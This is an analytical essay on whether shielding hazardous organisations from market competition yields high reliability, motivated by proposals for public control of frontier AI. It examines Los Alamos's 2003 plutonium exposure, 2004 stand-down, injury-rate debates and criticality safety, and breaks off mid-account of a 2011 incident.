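# Safety at US government laboratories: does freedom from market competition produce high reliability?

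## Why would freedom from market competition make an organisation safer, and why look at the national laboratories?

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Air traffic control is the usual example. Many of the best-known cases are public bodies or protected monopolies, and some people infer that shielding a dangerous technology from the market makes it safer. This inference matters for proposals to put frontier AI (the most capable AI systems) under government or consortium control.

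The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) offer a test of this idea. The best known, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons and handles plutonium with public money, and no company competes with it for that work. It has public insulation, meaning protection from market pressure through public funding, the absence of commercial rivals, or both. If insulation produces reliability, Los Alamos should be reliable.

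### The research on reliable organisations

The idea goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. It included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines; Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations; and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist. Most scholars of accidents at the time worked backwards from disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. The Berkeley group wanted to know why some organisations that looked bound to fail had not. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they began with the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility.

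Much of the research was observation. Over three years, researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time, with one watching the flight deck while another stood on the bridge. They found that the senior person made the decisions in routine operations, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem did. Crews trained constantly and duplicated a great deal. For example, one sailor watched another do a task, and a carrier had twenty different communication devices. Rochlin later listed the conditions under which such organisations work. Among the conditions are that the organisation must stay safe to keep its permission to operate, that it must also deliver a demanding service, and that it cannot learn by trial and error because it may not survive its first error.

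Popular versions of the theory focus on habits of mind. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay on the five maxims that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew up for managers, notes that the maxims largely concern ways of thinking and leave out factors other writers put first. Bourrier (2011) makes a similar complaint in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*. She writes that the original model defined a high-reliability organisation first by its dealings with the outside world, because society demanded operation without failure. The argument for insulating organisations from market competition belongs to this part of the theory.

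The first three organisations were all partly insulated from competition, so none could lose its customers to a rival that cut corners. The Navy and the Federal Aviation Administration are part of the federal government. PG&E has shareholders, but it also had a protected territory. According to the National Academies, private utilities of this kind get the exclusive right to supply an area in exchange for agreeing to serve every customer reliably at a reasonable cost.

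That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Berkeley group picked organisations that already had excellent records. Bourrier stresses that they never meant to draw a large sample and test it, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases by their results. The sample includes no failures and no competitive firms, so nobody can use it to tell whether insulation from competition made any difference. The researchers also studied parts of organisations: flight operations rather than the whole ship, and power generation rather than the whole utility. PG&E, the owner of Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno, California, in 2010, which Roberts lists among recent failures of reliability.

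The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his response to the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In some technologies, he argued, the parts interact in ways nobody foresees (complexity) and trouble spreads before operators can understand it (tight coupling). According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US government summary of the book, a major accident in such technologies becomes more probable over time whatever safety steps people take. The political scientist Scott Sagan sided with Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with US nuclear weapons, and cast the two schools as pessimists and optimists. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe that a reader could take Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or of robust defences.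 They fault both schools for loose definitions: air traffic control is safe, they say, because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample space between aircraft. But they accept Perrow's point that backups can create complexity and false confidence, which matters here because freedom from market competition is supposed to help an organisation afford backups.

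### How insulation is supposed to work

The argument is that in a competitive market, a firm that delays a product to check it, or spends on protection its customers cannot see, loses sales or earnings to a firm that does neither. Much of the harm from a catastrophe also falls on outsiders, so the firm has less incentive to prevent one than society does. De Bruijne and van Eeten's *Systems that Should Have Failed* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier on a chief executive who announces a 25 per cent cut in earnings to improve security for the good of the nation. Schneier expects the board to fire him, and says he would vote for it himself. He was writing about protection against attack, but the same reasoning applies to accidents.

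Public funding removes this penalty, because a legislature does not cut a laboratory's budget for finishing behind a competitor. A monopoly franchise can have a similar effect. Before California opened its electricity market, its utilities set retail prices under a cost-based system, so they did not lose customers by spending on spare equipment.

Managers who face no market competition can more easily afford the practices that the Berkeley researchers observed, such as spare capacity, training and stoppages. Spare capacity looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong, and training takes skilled people off the job. Stoppages are the most expensive of these practices and may be the most important. Schulman (2021), a member of the original group, describes control-room operators who shut down a reactor because its condition had moved outside anything that analysts had studied. He writes that reliable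 organisations accept errors of excess caution to suppress errors of overconfidence. Each error of excess caution costs money for a firm racing a rival to market.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an organisation with the resources for safety will use them for safety. Freedom from competition removes one reason to neglect safety, but doesn't give managers a reason to attend to it. They may spend the spare resources on something else, and whoever funds the organisation can still cut its budget or set a deadline.

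Schulman instead traces the reason to the public's dread of certain events, such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners. This dread does not fade between accidents. It threatens the organisation, but it also secures firm financial, political and regulatory support for the organisation's safety work. If he is right, ownership is secondary. A strictly regulated private company whose hazard frightens people could have all the backing it needs, while a public body whose hazards are out of sight might have little. His own examples come from both public and private organisations, and include commercial pilots who work for competing airlines and refuse to fly when they distrust the weather or the aircraft.

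### Three versions of the claim

The claim that insulation makes organisations safer could mean that it is sufficient for high reliability, so any organisation with public money and no rivals will become highly reliable. It could mean that insulation is necessary, so no organisation exposed to competition can be highly reliable. Or it could mean only that insulated organisations have fewer serious accidents, on average, than exposed ones with the same hazards.

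A poor safety record at Los Alamos would be enough to refute the claim that insulation from market competition is sufficient for safety. It would not affect the claim that insulation is necessary, because a failure under insulation does not show whether a competitive firm could succeed. It would count for or against the claim that insulation makes organisations safer on average only if Los Alamos were compared with other organisations.

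Even before anyone studied Los Alamos, there was evidence against the claim that insulation from the market is enough to make an organisation highly reliable. The US space agency NASA, which is publicly funded, lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, show that it had many of the traits on the Berkeley list. Before every flight, a formal review carried risks up from the engineers to senior managers, and staff had to resolve each anomaly from one flight before the next could leave. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, the contractor responsible for the booster rockets' rubber seals, suspected that the seals would fail in the cold, but they gave way because they could not support the suspicion with consistent data. In 2003 a team assessed the damage that debris had done to Columbia at launch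 and reported that its limited analysis showed no threat to the flight. Boin and van Eeten conclude that NASA's engineering culture had no means of handling a respected engineer's doubt when hard numbers did not support it. Public funding had not corrected this weakness. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that the Berkeley group never counted NASA as one of its cases, as Bourrier notes, but this defends only the theory and not the claim that insulation is enough.

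Organisations that faced a market and stayed reliable are the useful cases for testing whether reliability requires freedom from competition. De Bruijne and van Eeten point out that both Perrow's school and the Berkeley school would have expected privatisation and deregulation to damage essential services. They describe KPN Mobile, a Dutch telephone operator that had to cut costs drastically under what they call "cut-throat competition". Between 1996 and 2001 its customers multiplied sevenfold, and the share of calls that went through rose steadily. Incidents that affected customers increased by half, far less than the network grew.

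Their other case is the California Independent System Operator, which took over the state's high-voltage grid when California restructured its electricity industry. In the crisis of 2000 and 2001, generating companies withheld power to raise prices and the market stopped working. The operator's rolling blackouts totalled 27 hours over eight days and cut off about as much electricity as the state's homes use in an hour, which was within the normal range for the old utilities. The operator kept outages within that range with almost no margin. The rules required a reserve of 7 per cent, but Boin and van Eeten count 38 occasions when it was 1.5 per cent or less.

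Neither case settles the matter. The grid operator worked in a market but had no rival, so it is a poor example of an organisation under competition. Both studies measure whether the service kept running, and a dropped call is far less serious than a plutonium release. De Bruijne and van Eeten also raise the possibility, against their own reading, that these organisations had become reliable under monopoly and were slowly losing that reliability. Commercial aviation is a better counterexample. Airlines compete hard on price and their accidents can kill, yet Leveson and colleagues call the accident rate remarkably low. Airlines do fly under public air traffic control and close regulation, so the case shows that a competitive firm can be very safe inside a public safety system, but not that the market would have achieved this alone.

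The claim of **an average benefit** is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test. In its favour, the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Restructuring* found that the reliability of the US bulk power system appeared to be degrading after the industry opened to competition. The report attributed this to the grid's design as well as to incentives. Engineers had built the grid for utilities that each ran their own generation and transmission, with few links between them, but the new market needed many suppliers to trade across it. Restructuring also split one responsible organisation into many, so the splitting, the competition, or both could have caused any decline. De Bruijne and van Eeten surveyed the outage data and found no clear answer, though in California they found more overloaded lines and other signs of a system nearer to failure.

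A fair test would compare organisations insulated from market competition with organisations exposed to it that handle the same hazard and count accidents in the same way. Leveson and colleagues make the general point in criticising Perrow's ranking of whole industries, arguing that one must ask "likelihood of what?" before a comparison of likelihoods means much.

### Who owns, runs and inspects the laboratories

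DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and Congress pays for most of their work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, is responsible for the nuclear weapons programme and oversees Los Alamos. The most dangerous work at Los Alamos happens in a building called PF-4. Workers there handle plutonium in gloveboxes, which are sealed, ventilated enclosures with gloves built into the walls, and make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium is harmful if inhaled, and too much of it in one place can start an unintended nuclear chain reaction, called a criticality accident, which can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation.

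The government owns the site and the plutonium at Los Alamos, but a contractor runs the laboratory and employs its staff. Contractors run all but one of DOE's laboratories. People often call these laboratories government-run, and official documents can encourage them. *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, opens by saying that NNSA operates the laboratory and names the contractor two paragraphs later. From the 1940s the contractor was the University of California, whose Berkeley campus later housed the reliability research. After a string of management failures, DOE decided in 2003 to open the contract to other bidders. In June 2006 the contract passed to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university and three companies, Bechtel National, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International.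 Another consortium, Triad National Security, replaced it in 2018.

The owner is separate enough from the operator to penalise it. In July 2007 DOE proposed civil penalties of $3 million against the university and $300,000 against its successor, after a police search found classified documents and a USB drive in a subcontractor's home.

Several bodies inspect Los Alamos. NNSA keeps a site office there, and DOE has its own oversight staff and an inspector general. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises on safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites, also has representatives at the laboratory. GAO audits the laboratory for Congress. This scrutiny leaves a far fuller public record than a private firm with the same troubles would have published, which is much of the reason for studying the laboratories.

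GAO counted 23 accidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 that were serious enough to investigate. Some workers were seriously injured, and none died. This record is hard to interpret because no company makes plutonium pits for a competitive market, which leaves no commercial equivalent for comparison. The nearest comparisons are with DOE's other laboratories and other organisations that handle nuclear material, and most of those are also partly insulated from competition.

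## What happened in the 2004 Los Alamos stand-down, and was the laboratory less safe than its peers?

In July 2004 Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos, ordered a stand-down, a suspension of work until managers have reviewed safety or security. It covered almost the whole laboratory and did not officially end until May 2005. A firm with competitors would have found it very hard to afford such a long stop. The order set off a public argument, in which both sides cited figures, about whether Los Alamos was more dangerous than other laboratories.

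### The plutonium exposure of August 2003

The trouble began almost a year before the stand-down. On 5 August 2003, two workers in a PF-4 storage room were checking packages of plutonium-238 residues against an inventory list. (Los Alamos makes this form of plutonium into small heaters for spacecraft.) An air monitor sounded and the workers left at once, but both had already inhaled some of the plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation of the August 5, 2003, Pu-238 Multiple Uptake* (2003) traces the release to a package that had degraded in storage.

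The package consisted of an inner can, a plastic bag and an outer can, and it had sat in the room since 1996. Investigators appointed by the National Nuclear Security Administration found that heat, radiation and chemical reactions had broken down the contents until the two inner layers failed. Corrosion then sealed the outer can's seams, which normally let gas out, and pressure built up inside. When one of the workers handled the package, some corrosion came loose and contaminated gas escaped.

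Each worker received a dose of about 2 to 3 rem, below the DOE limit of 5 rem a year. The investigators attributed this to luck. They thought the doses might have been orders of magnitude higher if the leak had faced one of the workers, or if the pressure had risen further before the can gave way.

Los Alamos had several warnings before the 2003 accident. In 1994 a cloth that workers had used to clean a plutonium-238 glovebox caught fire in a can overnight. Staff then inspected similar packages in the same storage room and opened one that had corrosion seeping from under its lid, and the cloth inside ignited. An inquiry recommended changes, but the 2003 investigators judged the laboratory's response ineffective or inadequate. In March 2000 the same group had another release, which exposed eight workers and gave three of them doses well over the limit. A month before the 2003 accident, DOE's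 enforcement office wrote to the laboratory that its nuclear safety was declining. The directorate that had the accident was also doing much of the research on storing plutonium safely.

The investigators found that the division in charge had not balanced its programme against protecting its workers, and that DOE, NNSA and the laboratory had all accepted risks without understanding how large they were. The laboratory stopped some work in PF-4 and began corrections, but had not finished them when the whole site stopped work the following July.

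### One week in July 2004

On 7 July 2004, staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. Two days later, managers halted nearly all work with nuclear material at the laboratory's Critical Experiments Facility. According to a memo by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's site representative, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 16, 2004* (Keilers, 2004), a custodian had put a powdered item into a shed where the safety rules allowed no powder, without first checking how much hazardous material was already there.

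The laser accident happened on 14 July. *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation*, by Odom, a laser safety officer at the laboratory, gives the fullest account. That morning Nanos had called all staff to a briefing on the missing disks and stressed the importance of following procedures. About an hour after the briefing, an undergraduate and her supervisor were trying to see particles of simulated soil floating in a chamber. The supervisor believed he had disabled the laser and that only its white flash lamp was lighting the particles. He looked through the rear window, said he could see them, and invited her to look. Neither was wearing eye protection. The laser was firing at roughly a thousand times the level considered safe for the eye, and it burned a hole in her left retina, permanently destroying that eye's central vision.

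The supervisor told the clinic that the laser had been off, so the clinic diagnosed a detached retina unrelated to work. A specialist identified a laser injury the next morning, but the division head did not hear of it until 5:30 that afternoon. The day after the accident, the supervisor also asked the student to sign a safety document dated more than two weeks earlier.

This man had worked at Los Alamos for 23 years and won four national research awards. Colleagues generally thought his safety practices were good, yet none could remember seeing him wear laser goggles in recent years. His acting group leader had been in the post for about six months and had not walked through the laser laboratory in that time. Odom writes that managers had concluded that he worked safely because of his scientific achievements and his lack of previous accidents.

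Nanos learned of the injury on the morning of 16 July and ordered the stand-down the same day. In a later meeting he told staff that some powerful people in Congress thought scientists could not be trusted. He said of what he called the wilful flouting of rules, "I don't care how many people I have to fire to make it stop."

The disks never existed, so no secrets were lost. The university, NNSA and the FBI each investigated and reached this conclusion, and Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, testified to it in March 2005 at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that nobody then created, and that the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error. Brooks told the committee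 that the real failure was taking several months to find out what had happened.

### How the laboratory restarted

Over the following days the laboratory and NNSA's site office sorted the work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level.

| Risk level | Activities | Typical work | Needed before restart | Approved for normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | A meeting between each employee and a supervisor, plus reading and training | All by 18 August 2004 |
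| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | A self-assessment, a review board, and approval by the director and NNSA's site manager | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December 2004 |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Nuclear material, classified disks | The same, plus an independent review of the facility | 21% by 25 October, 47% by 16 December 2004, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

During the stand-down, managers exempted work they considered critical to the mission or necessary for safety and security, and it continued under special NNSA oversight. This included some explosive tests for the weapons programme, which remained under that oversight until May 2005.

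The reviews found about 3,400 safety and security concerns. Teams had to fix 430 of them before work could resume and could leave another 3,047 until afterwards. GAO says the 430 came from self-assessments of moderate and high-risk work, an average of ten for each of those 43 activities (author's calculation). GAO does not say how serious they were. Even so, it is hard to argue that the dangerous work was in good order when so many concerns had to be fixed before it could restart.

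The restart fell behind schedule. In mid-September the safety board's staff reported that NNSA and the laboratory would narrow the final readiness reviews "because of mounting schedule pressure" (Burns and Keilers, 2004, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 17, 2004*). Reviewers normally rechecked areas that the self-assessments had passed, but now they would do so only if they came across a new problem. NNSA thought that the strong review board and the outsiders on the self-assessment teams made up for the reduced checking.

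### Why nobody knows what it cost

The laboratory put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, and NNSA put it at $370 million. Most of the gap arises because they accounted differently for people who were partly back at work.

GAO illustrates this with an imaginary unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. While all work is stopped, both methods count $10,000 a day. Once the low-risk work resumes, the laboratory's method counts only the remaining 60 per cent, or $6,000 a day. When the moderate-risk work resumes too, it counts $1,000. NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 a day until the last high-risk activity restarts, even though the staff may by then be spending 90 per cent of their time on normal work.

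The other large difference was overheads. NNSA added $154 million for management and other support. The laboratory counted support staff only for the days their own work had stopped. GAO calculated that the laboratory's total would have been about $155 million if it had also included support for the programmes still waiting to restart.

NNSA chose its method of estimating the cost because it could not check the laboratory's. Two weeks into the stand-down, NNSA told the laboratory to track the costs, but the laboratory estimated how its staff were spending their time instead of recording it. Its finance chief said proper records would have needed over 4,000 new accounting codes. GAO concluded that by then nobody could work out the true cost. NNSA accepted that its own figure was too high and described it as an upper bound. Neither estimate specifically included the cost of fixing the 3,047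 remaining concerns. The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion a year, so the stand-down cost between 6 and 18 per cent of a year's spending (author's calculation).

### Who paid, and what was late

Taxpayers paid nearly all of the stand-down's cost. At the time, the University of California ran Los Alamos under a contract that reimbursed its reasonable costs and allowed it to stop work for safety. NNSA at first questioned whether the laboratory had the authority to order the stand-down, then agreed that it did. NNSA challenged only $14.3 million, made up of $8 million in staff costs for the first two days and $6.3 million in subcontractors' claims and other extras. The two sides were still negotiating over this amount in late 2005. Even if the university lost all of it, it would recover 88 per cent of the laboratory's estimate of the cost, or 96 per cent of NNSA's.

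Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) reports that NNSA cut the university's 2004 management fee of $8.7 million by $5.1 million because the episode had revealed weak control of classified material. Joe Barton, who chaired the House committee, supported the stand-down but thought the cut was too small. In a written statement, he blamed the university's mismanagement for making the stand-down necessary and said the university should pay part of the cost.

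Most of the delays were modest. The final design review for the refurbished W76, a Navy warhead, came three months late, but the laboratory still expected to meet the 2007 production date. A large X-ray machine for weapons tests slipped six months. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed a training course, and some went into the field without it. Tests of radiation detectors for border crossings started more than five months late, partly because of the separate closure of the Critical Experiments Facility. NASA had wanted 72 plutonium heaters for its Pluto probe. The 2003 exposure had already cut the order to 36, and the stand-down cut it to 23. NASA made up the shortfall with old stock.

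Programme managers told GAO that almost all the work had recovered by the end of September 2005. They caught up by dropping some tests, spending less time analysing others and using up the slack in their schedules. The pit production plan, for example, fitted twelve months of production into ten. The long safety stop therefore added to production pressure (pressure to meet output or schedule targets at the expense of safety) after work resumed.

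### The argument over "cowboy culture"

Nanos blamed a "cowboy culture" among his scientists, and many of them were furious. Keinigs, a physicist with 23 years at the laboratory, wrote to the newsletter of the American Physical Society that one incident, which probably had not happened, did not amount to a pattern of contempt for rules. He pointed out that a senator from New Mexico had called the missing disks an apparent "false positive" within a week of the stand-down order. By then members of Congress had talked of lie detector tests for everyone with access and of making scientists afraid.

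Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, compared a decade of recordable injury rates in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004). These rates measure work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, per 100 full-time workers a year. He found that from 2000 onwards Los Alamos had the lowest rates of the comparable DOE laboratories. It even did better than DuPont, a chemical company well known for industrial safety. He added that classified disks had also gone missing at Sandia and at DOE's Albuquerque office, but that nobody had called the staff there cowboys.

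Lee McAtee, the laboratory's head of health and safety, replied on its behalf in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (McAtee, 2005). He compared Los Alamos with all 27 of DOE's research contractors. Their average rate in July 2004 was 1.7 and Los Alamos's was 1.9, which he called close to the mean but far from the best. He also said that progress had reversed, as the rate had fallen from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001 but had risen since.

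Holian (2005), replying in the same issue, gave yearly figures for Los Alamos of 5.6, 3.5, 2.6, 1.9, 1.8, 2.0 and 1.9 from 1997 to 2003. For the end of 2003, he put Livermore at 3.3, Sandia at 3.2 and Oak Ridge at 2.3. He had left out the department-wide average because it included offices that only do paperwork and sites that had closed.

Holian puts the 2001 injury rate at 1.8, while McAtee puts it at 1.5. McAtee's claim of a reversal depends on the lower figure; in Holian's data, the rate had been flat since 2000. They may have counted different groups, because Holian included everyone on the site, even outside construction and maintenance workers. On either set of figures, if safety is measured by ordinary injuries, Los Alamos was much safer than it had been in the 1990s and about as safe as similar laboratories.

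Holian's most awkward finding for Nanos was that the injury rate rose during the stand-down. The rate was 2.0 for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September. If people worked about the same number of hours each month, the rate for July to September alone must have been about 3.5 (author's calculation). With a workforce of 14,000, the figure given in Physics Today, that means about 120 injuries in three months, compared with 70 at the earlier rate. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

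Holian blamed stress, rushed deadlines and the director's threats. Staff may also have become more willing to report small injuries after seeing what happened when one was hidden. He offers no evidence to distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be true.

By this time neither side trusted the other. Physics Today surveyed its 414 subscribers at Los Alamos and found that 59 per cent had never received the issue with Holian's article. A spokesman said the laboratory would never keep such a publication from its employees and was investigating. Holian told the magazine that he was not much of a conspiracy theorist, but that almost everybody had assumed malice.

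### Why injury rates say little about catastrophes

Ordinary injuries come mostly from ladders, cables, chemicals and tools. The catastrophes people fear from a plutonium laboratory would come from a fire, a large release or a criticality accident. The precautions against the two kinds overlap only partly, so a site can get better at preventing one kind without getting better at preventing the other.

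The plutonium exposure of August 2003 injured two people at most. On a site of 14,000, two cases raise the yearly injury rate by about 0.01, which disappears when the figure is rounded. A slightly different leak might have given the same two workers enormous doses, and the rate would still have risen by only 0.01. The violation at the Critical Experiments Facility and two electrical near misses in the months before the stand-down added nothing to the rate because they hurt nobody. In one near miss, subcontractors opening an electrical cabinet narrowly escaped death or serious injury, and in the other, a crane struck an overhead power line.

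Nearly all the high-risk work at Los Alamos stopped between July and September 2004, and the injury rate went up. The rate therefore did not mainly reflect the danger of work with plutonium and explosives.

Seven years, the length of Holian's series, is also too short to compare laboratories by their record of catastrophes. Suppose one laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over seven years, the first has a 93 per cent chance of no catastrophe and the second a 99 per cent chance (author's calculation). Both will probably have none, although the first is ten times as likely to have one in any given year. With events this rare, investigators have to look at near misses and the condition of the safeguards, which are much harder to rank laboratories by.

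The Las Vegas Sun's *Nuclear mistakes*, an editorial on a later audit, makes a similar point with a case from 2005. A Los Alamos worker opened a package from another laboratory and contaminated himself with radioactive material. He did not find out for 11 days, during which he spread it to his home and to relatives' houses in Colorado and Kansas. An injury table would count this as one case at most, the same as a broken leg.

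Holian's figures are good evidence against the charge he set out to answer, that the staff were careless people in general. But they cannot show that the plutonium was handled safely. Inferring that from his figures would repeat the mistake of the managers who judged a scientist's laser safety by his awards and clean record.

### Was Los Alamos worse than its peers?

Senior managers cited a negative trend as a reason for the stand-down. GAO reports that the laboratory recorded 98 safety, security and environmental occurrences between July 2003 and June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002.

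The rise of 17 events could be due to chance. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, their yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the difference between two counts has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their sum. The sum here is 179, which gives a standard deviation of 13.4, so the rise is about 1.3 standard deviations (author's calculation). Two years with no real change between them would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The count also combines events as different as a sewage discharge and a release of radiation, and it can rise because people report more. It doesn't rule out a real decline in safety, but it would have been a weak reason to close a laboratory.

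Other laboratories were having similar accidents. *SOR 2005-01* (2005), a DOE report on laser safety, describes a graduate student at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York who burned both retinas in September 2003. He too was not wearing goggles, and his supervisor had installed the laser without the required safety review. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, reported a laser eye injury to a researcher in the same quarter as the one at Los Alamos. GAO later counted nearly 60 serious accidents and near misses since 2000 at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, with no deaths. GAO attributed them largely to long-standing management weaknesses, a description that NNSA disputed, according to Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007).

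The case that Los Alamos was less safe than its peers rests on the judgement of people who had inspected it. NNSA's site manager, who arrived in April 2004, told GAO that the laboratory's safety culture was much less rigorous than at other DOE facilities and that it was ten years behind them in adopting safe working practices. Laboratory officials described a long-standing attitude that precautions were cumbersome and not really necessary. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management found that employees regarded excessive safety and security rules as an obstacle to science. The repeated plutonium-238 accidents are consistent with these accounts.

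Los Alamos was probably no worse than its peers at preventing everyday injuries, but there is reasonable evidence that it was worse at controlling its most dangerous work. The second judgement is less certain because it relies on investigations at one site, without a comparable count of failures at the others, and on the opinions of officials, some of whom shared responsibility for the problems.

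"Cowboy culture" was still a poor diagnosis. The supervisor in the laser accident ignored the rules, but his managers had approved a vague work plan and did not monitor his laser work. The workers in the plutonium accident did nothing reckless. They picked up a package that their employer had left to corrode for seven years. The investigators of the laser accident also recommended giving staff a way to report unsafe practices without fear of punishment, which is harder to provide when the director threatens mass dismissals.

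### Does the stand-down support the case for insulation?

In one respect, the stand-down supports the idea that freedom from market competition helps produce high reliability. Los Alamos stopped its most hazardous work for months, paid its staff throughout, and recovered nearly all the cost. No commercial rival took its customers. The Navy and NASA rearranged their plans and waited, and the work that did move went mostly to other DOE laboratories. A company in a competitive market that lost 6 to 18 per cent of a year's budget would have had to explain the loss to shareholders, and some of its customers might not have come back. The reliable organisations Schulman describes accept errors of excess caution. If the stand-down was such an error, it was a very expensive one, and Los Alamos could make it because it was a public laboratory insulated from the market.

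But an organisation with the money to stop work may still not stop in time. The laboratory had the same public money in 1994, when the first cloth caught fire, and in 2000, when eight workers were exposed, but it spent little of it on this problem. The investigators of the 2003 accident found that DOE and its contractors had treated unsafe plutonium packages as a leftover from the past, to be fixed as funding became available. Keilers reports that the resources committed to training at Los Alamos fell by half between 1994 and 2002. Freedom from competition is supposed to protect both spare capacity and training. The laboratory stopped work in 2004 only after a student was blinded, two disks that had never existed were reported missing, and Congress became angry.

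Reimbursing a contractor for the costs of a stand-down also gives it less reason to prevent the conditions that make one necessary, which was Barton's complaint. The university was only partly protected, because it lost more than half of its fee for the year and in 2006 had to share the contract with three companies. But the government imposed these penalties as a demanding customer, and they worked by reducing the university's protection.

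A laboratory that loses little money by stopping work may also be more likely to stop work indiscriminately. After Brookhaven had its own laser injury, the contractor that runs it, Brookhaven Science Associates, halted all laser work at the site and let everything else continue. Before July 2004, NNSA's manager at Los Alamos had discussed a similar approach, with limited stand-downs at individual facilities, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan. Nanos stopped 341 low-risk activities along with 43 more dangerous ones. In Nanos's defence, McAtee says he had little confidence that the institution had identified its own risks. Without that confidence, a director cannot easily tell which parts are safe to leave open.

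The stand-down's results were disappointing for so large an effort. By late 2005 GAO knew of at least three serious accidents since it began in which people had not followed procedures. In March 2005 several employees took off their protective equipment in a contaminated area and breathed radioactive particles. In June two workers inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks. In 2013 the laboratory had to pause work in PF-4 again, this time over its precautions against criticality accidents.

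## Why do lapses in preventing accidental chain reactions keep recurring at Los Alamos?

Los Alamos stopped most plutonium work in PF-4 on 27 June 2013, and some of it had still not resumed four years later, a far longer pause than the 2004 stand-down. Although no chain reaction had taken place, the laboratory could not show that its precautions would prevent one, and most of the specialists who were supposed to check those precautions had resigned.

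### What makes plutonium go critical

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases about three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, escape from the material, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. Engineers use k for the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 the reaction sustains itself and the plutonium is critical, and above 1 the reaction grows. After a hundred generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 130 if k is 0.98 but grow to about 7,200 if k is 1.02 (author's calculation). In plutonium metal, a hundred generations take roughly a millionth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to react.

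More plutonium raises k, because a neutron has more nuclei to hit on its way out. A compact lump also has a higher k than a thin rod of the same mass, because it has less surface through which neutrons can escape. Two pieces that are safe apart can go critical side by side, since neutrons leaving one enter the other. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split plutonium much more readily, so plutonium dissolved in water can go critical with far less mass than dry metal. Nearby steel, water or human hands can also reflect escaping neutrons back into the plutonium.

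These effects can make the common-sense response the wrong one. In *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, the former NNSA safety chief Don Nichols describes an operator who noticed that the liquid in a stirring machine was going critical. The operator switched the stirrer off, which made things worse.

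*A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017), from the same investigation, reports at least 60 criticality accidents worldwide, which killed 21 people. Three of the dead worked at Los Alamos. In 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a tungsten brick while stacking bricks around a piece of plutonium, and in 1946 Louis Slotin's screwdriver slipped and let a beryllium shell close around a plutonium core. The brick and the shell both reflected neutrons back into the plutonium. Cecil Kelley's accident happened in 1958 while he was stirring a tank that contained plutonium residues.

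To prevent such accidents, specialists write an evaluation of each operation. They calculate k for normal work and for anything that could credibly go wrong, such as a leak or a fire, and then set limits on mass, spacing and containers. US standards also call for "double contingency": an accident should be possible only if at least two unlikely, independent changes happen at the same time. If two independent failures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of both is 1 in a million. But if a single misunderstanding can cause both, the chance may be as high as 1 in 1,000.

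### Eight rods and a photograph

In early August 2011, staff in PF-4 cast eight plutonium rods and put them in a glovebox, four in each of two storage locations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) describes what followed. A researcher wanted photographs of the rods. The project's lead engineer, who had permission to use the glovebox, planned to hold up each rod for the camera.

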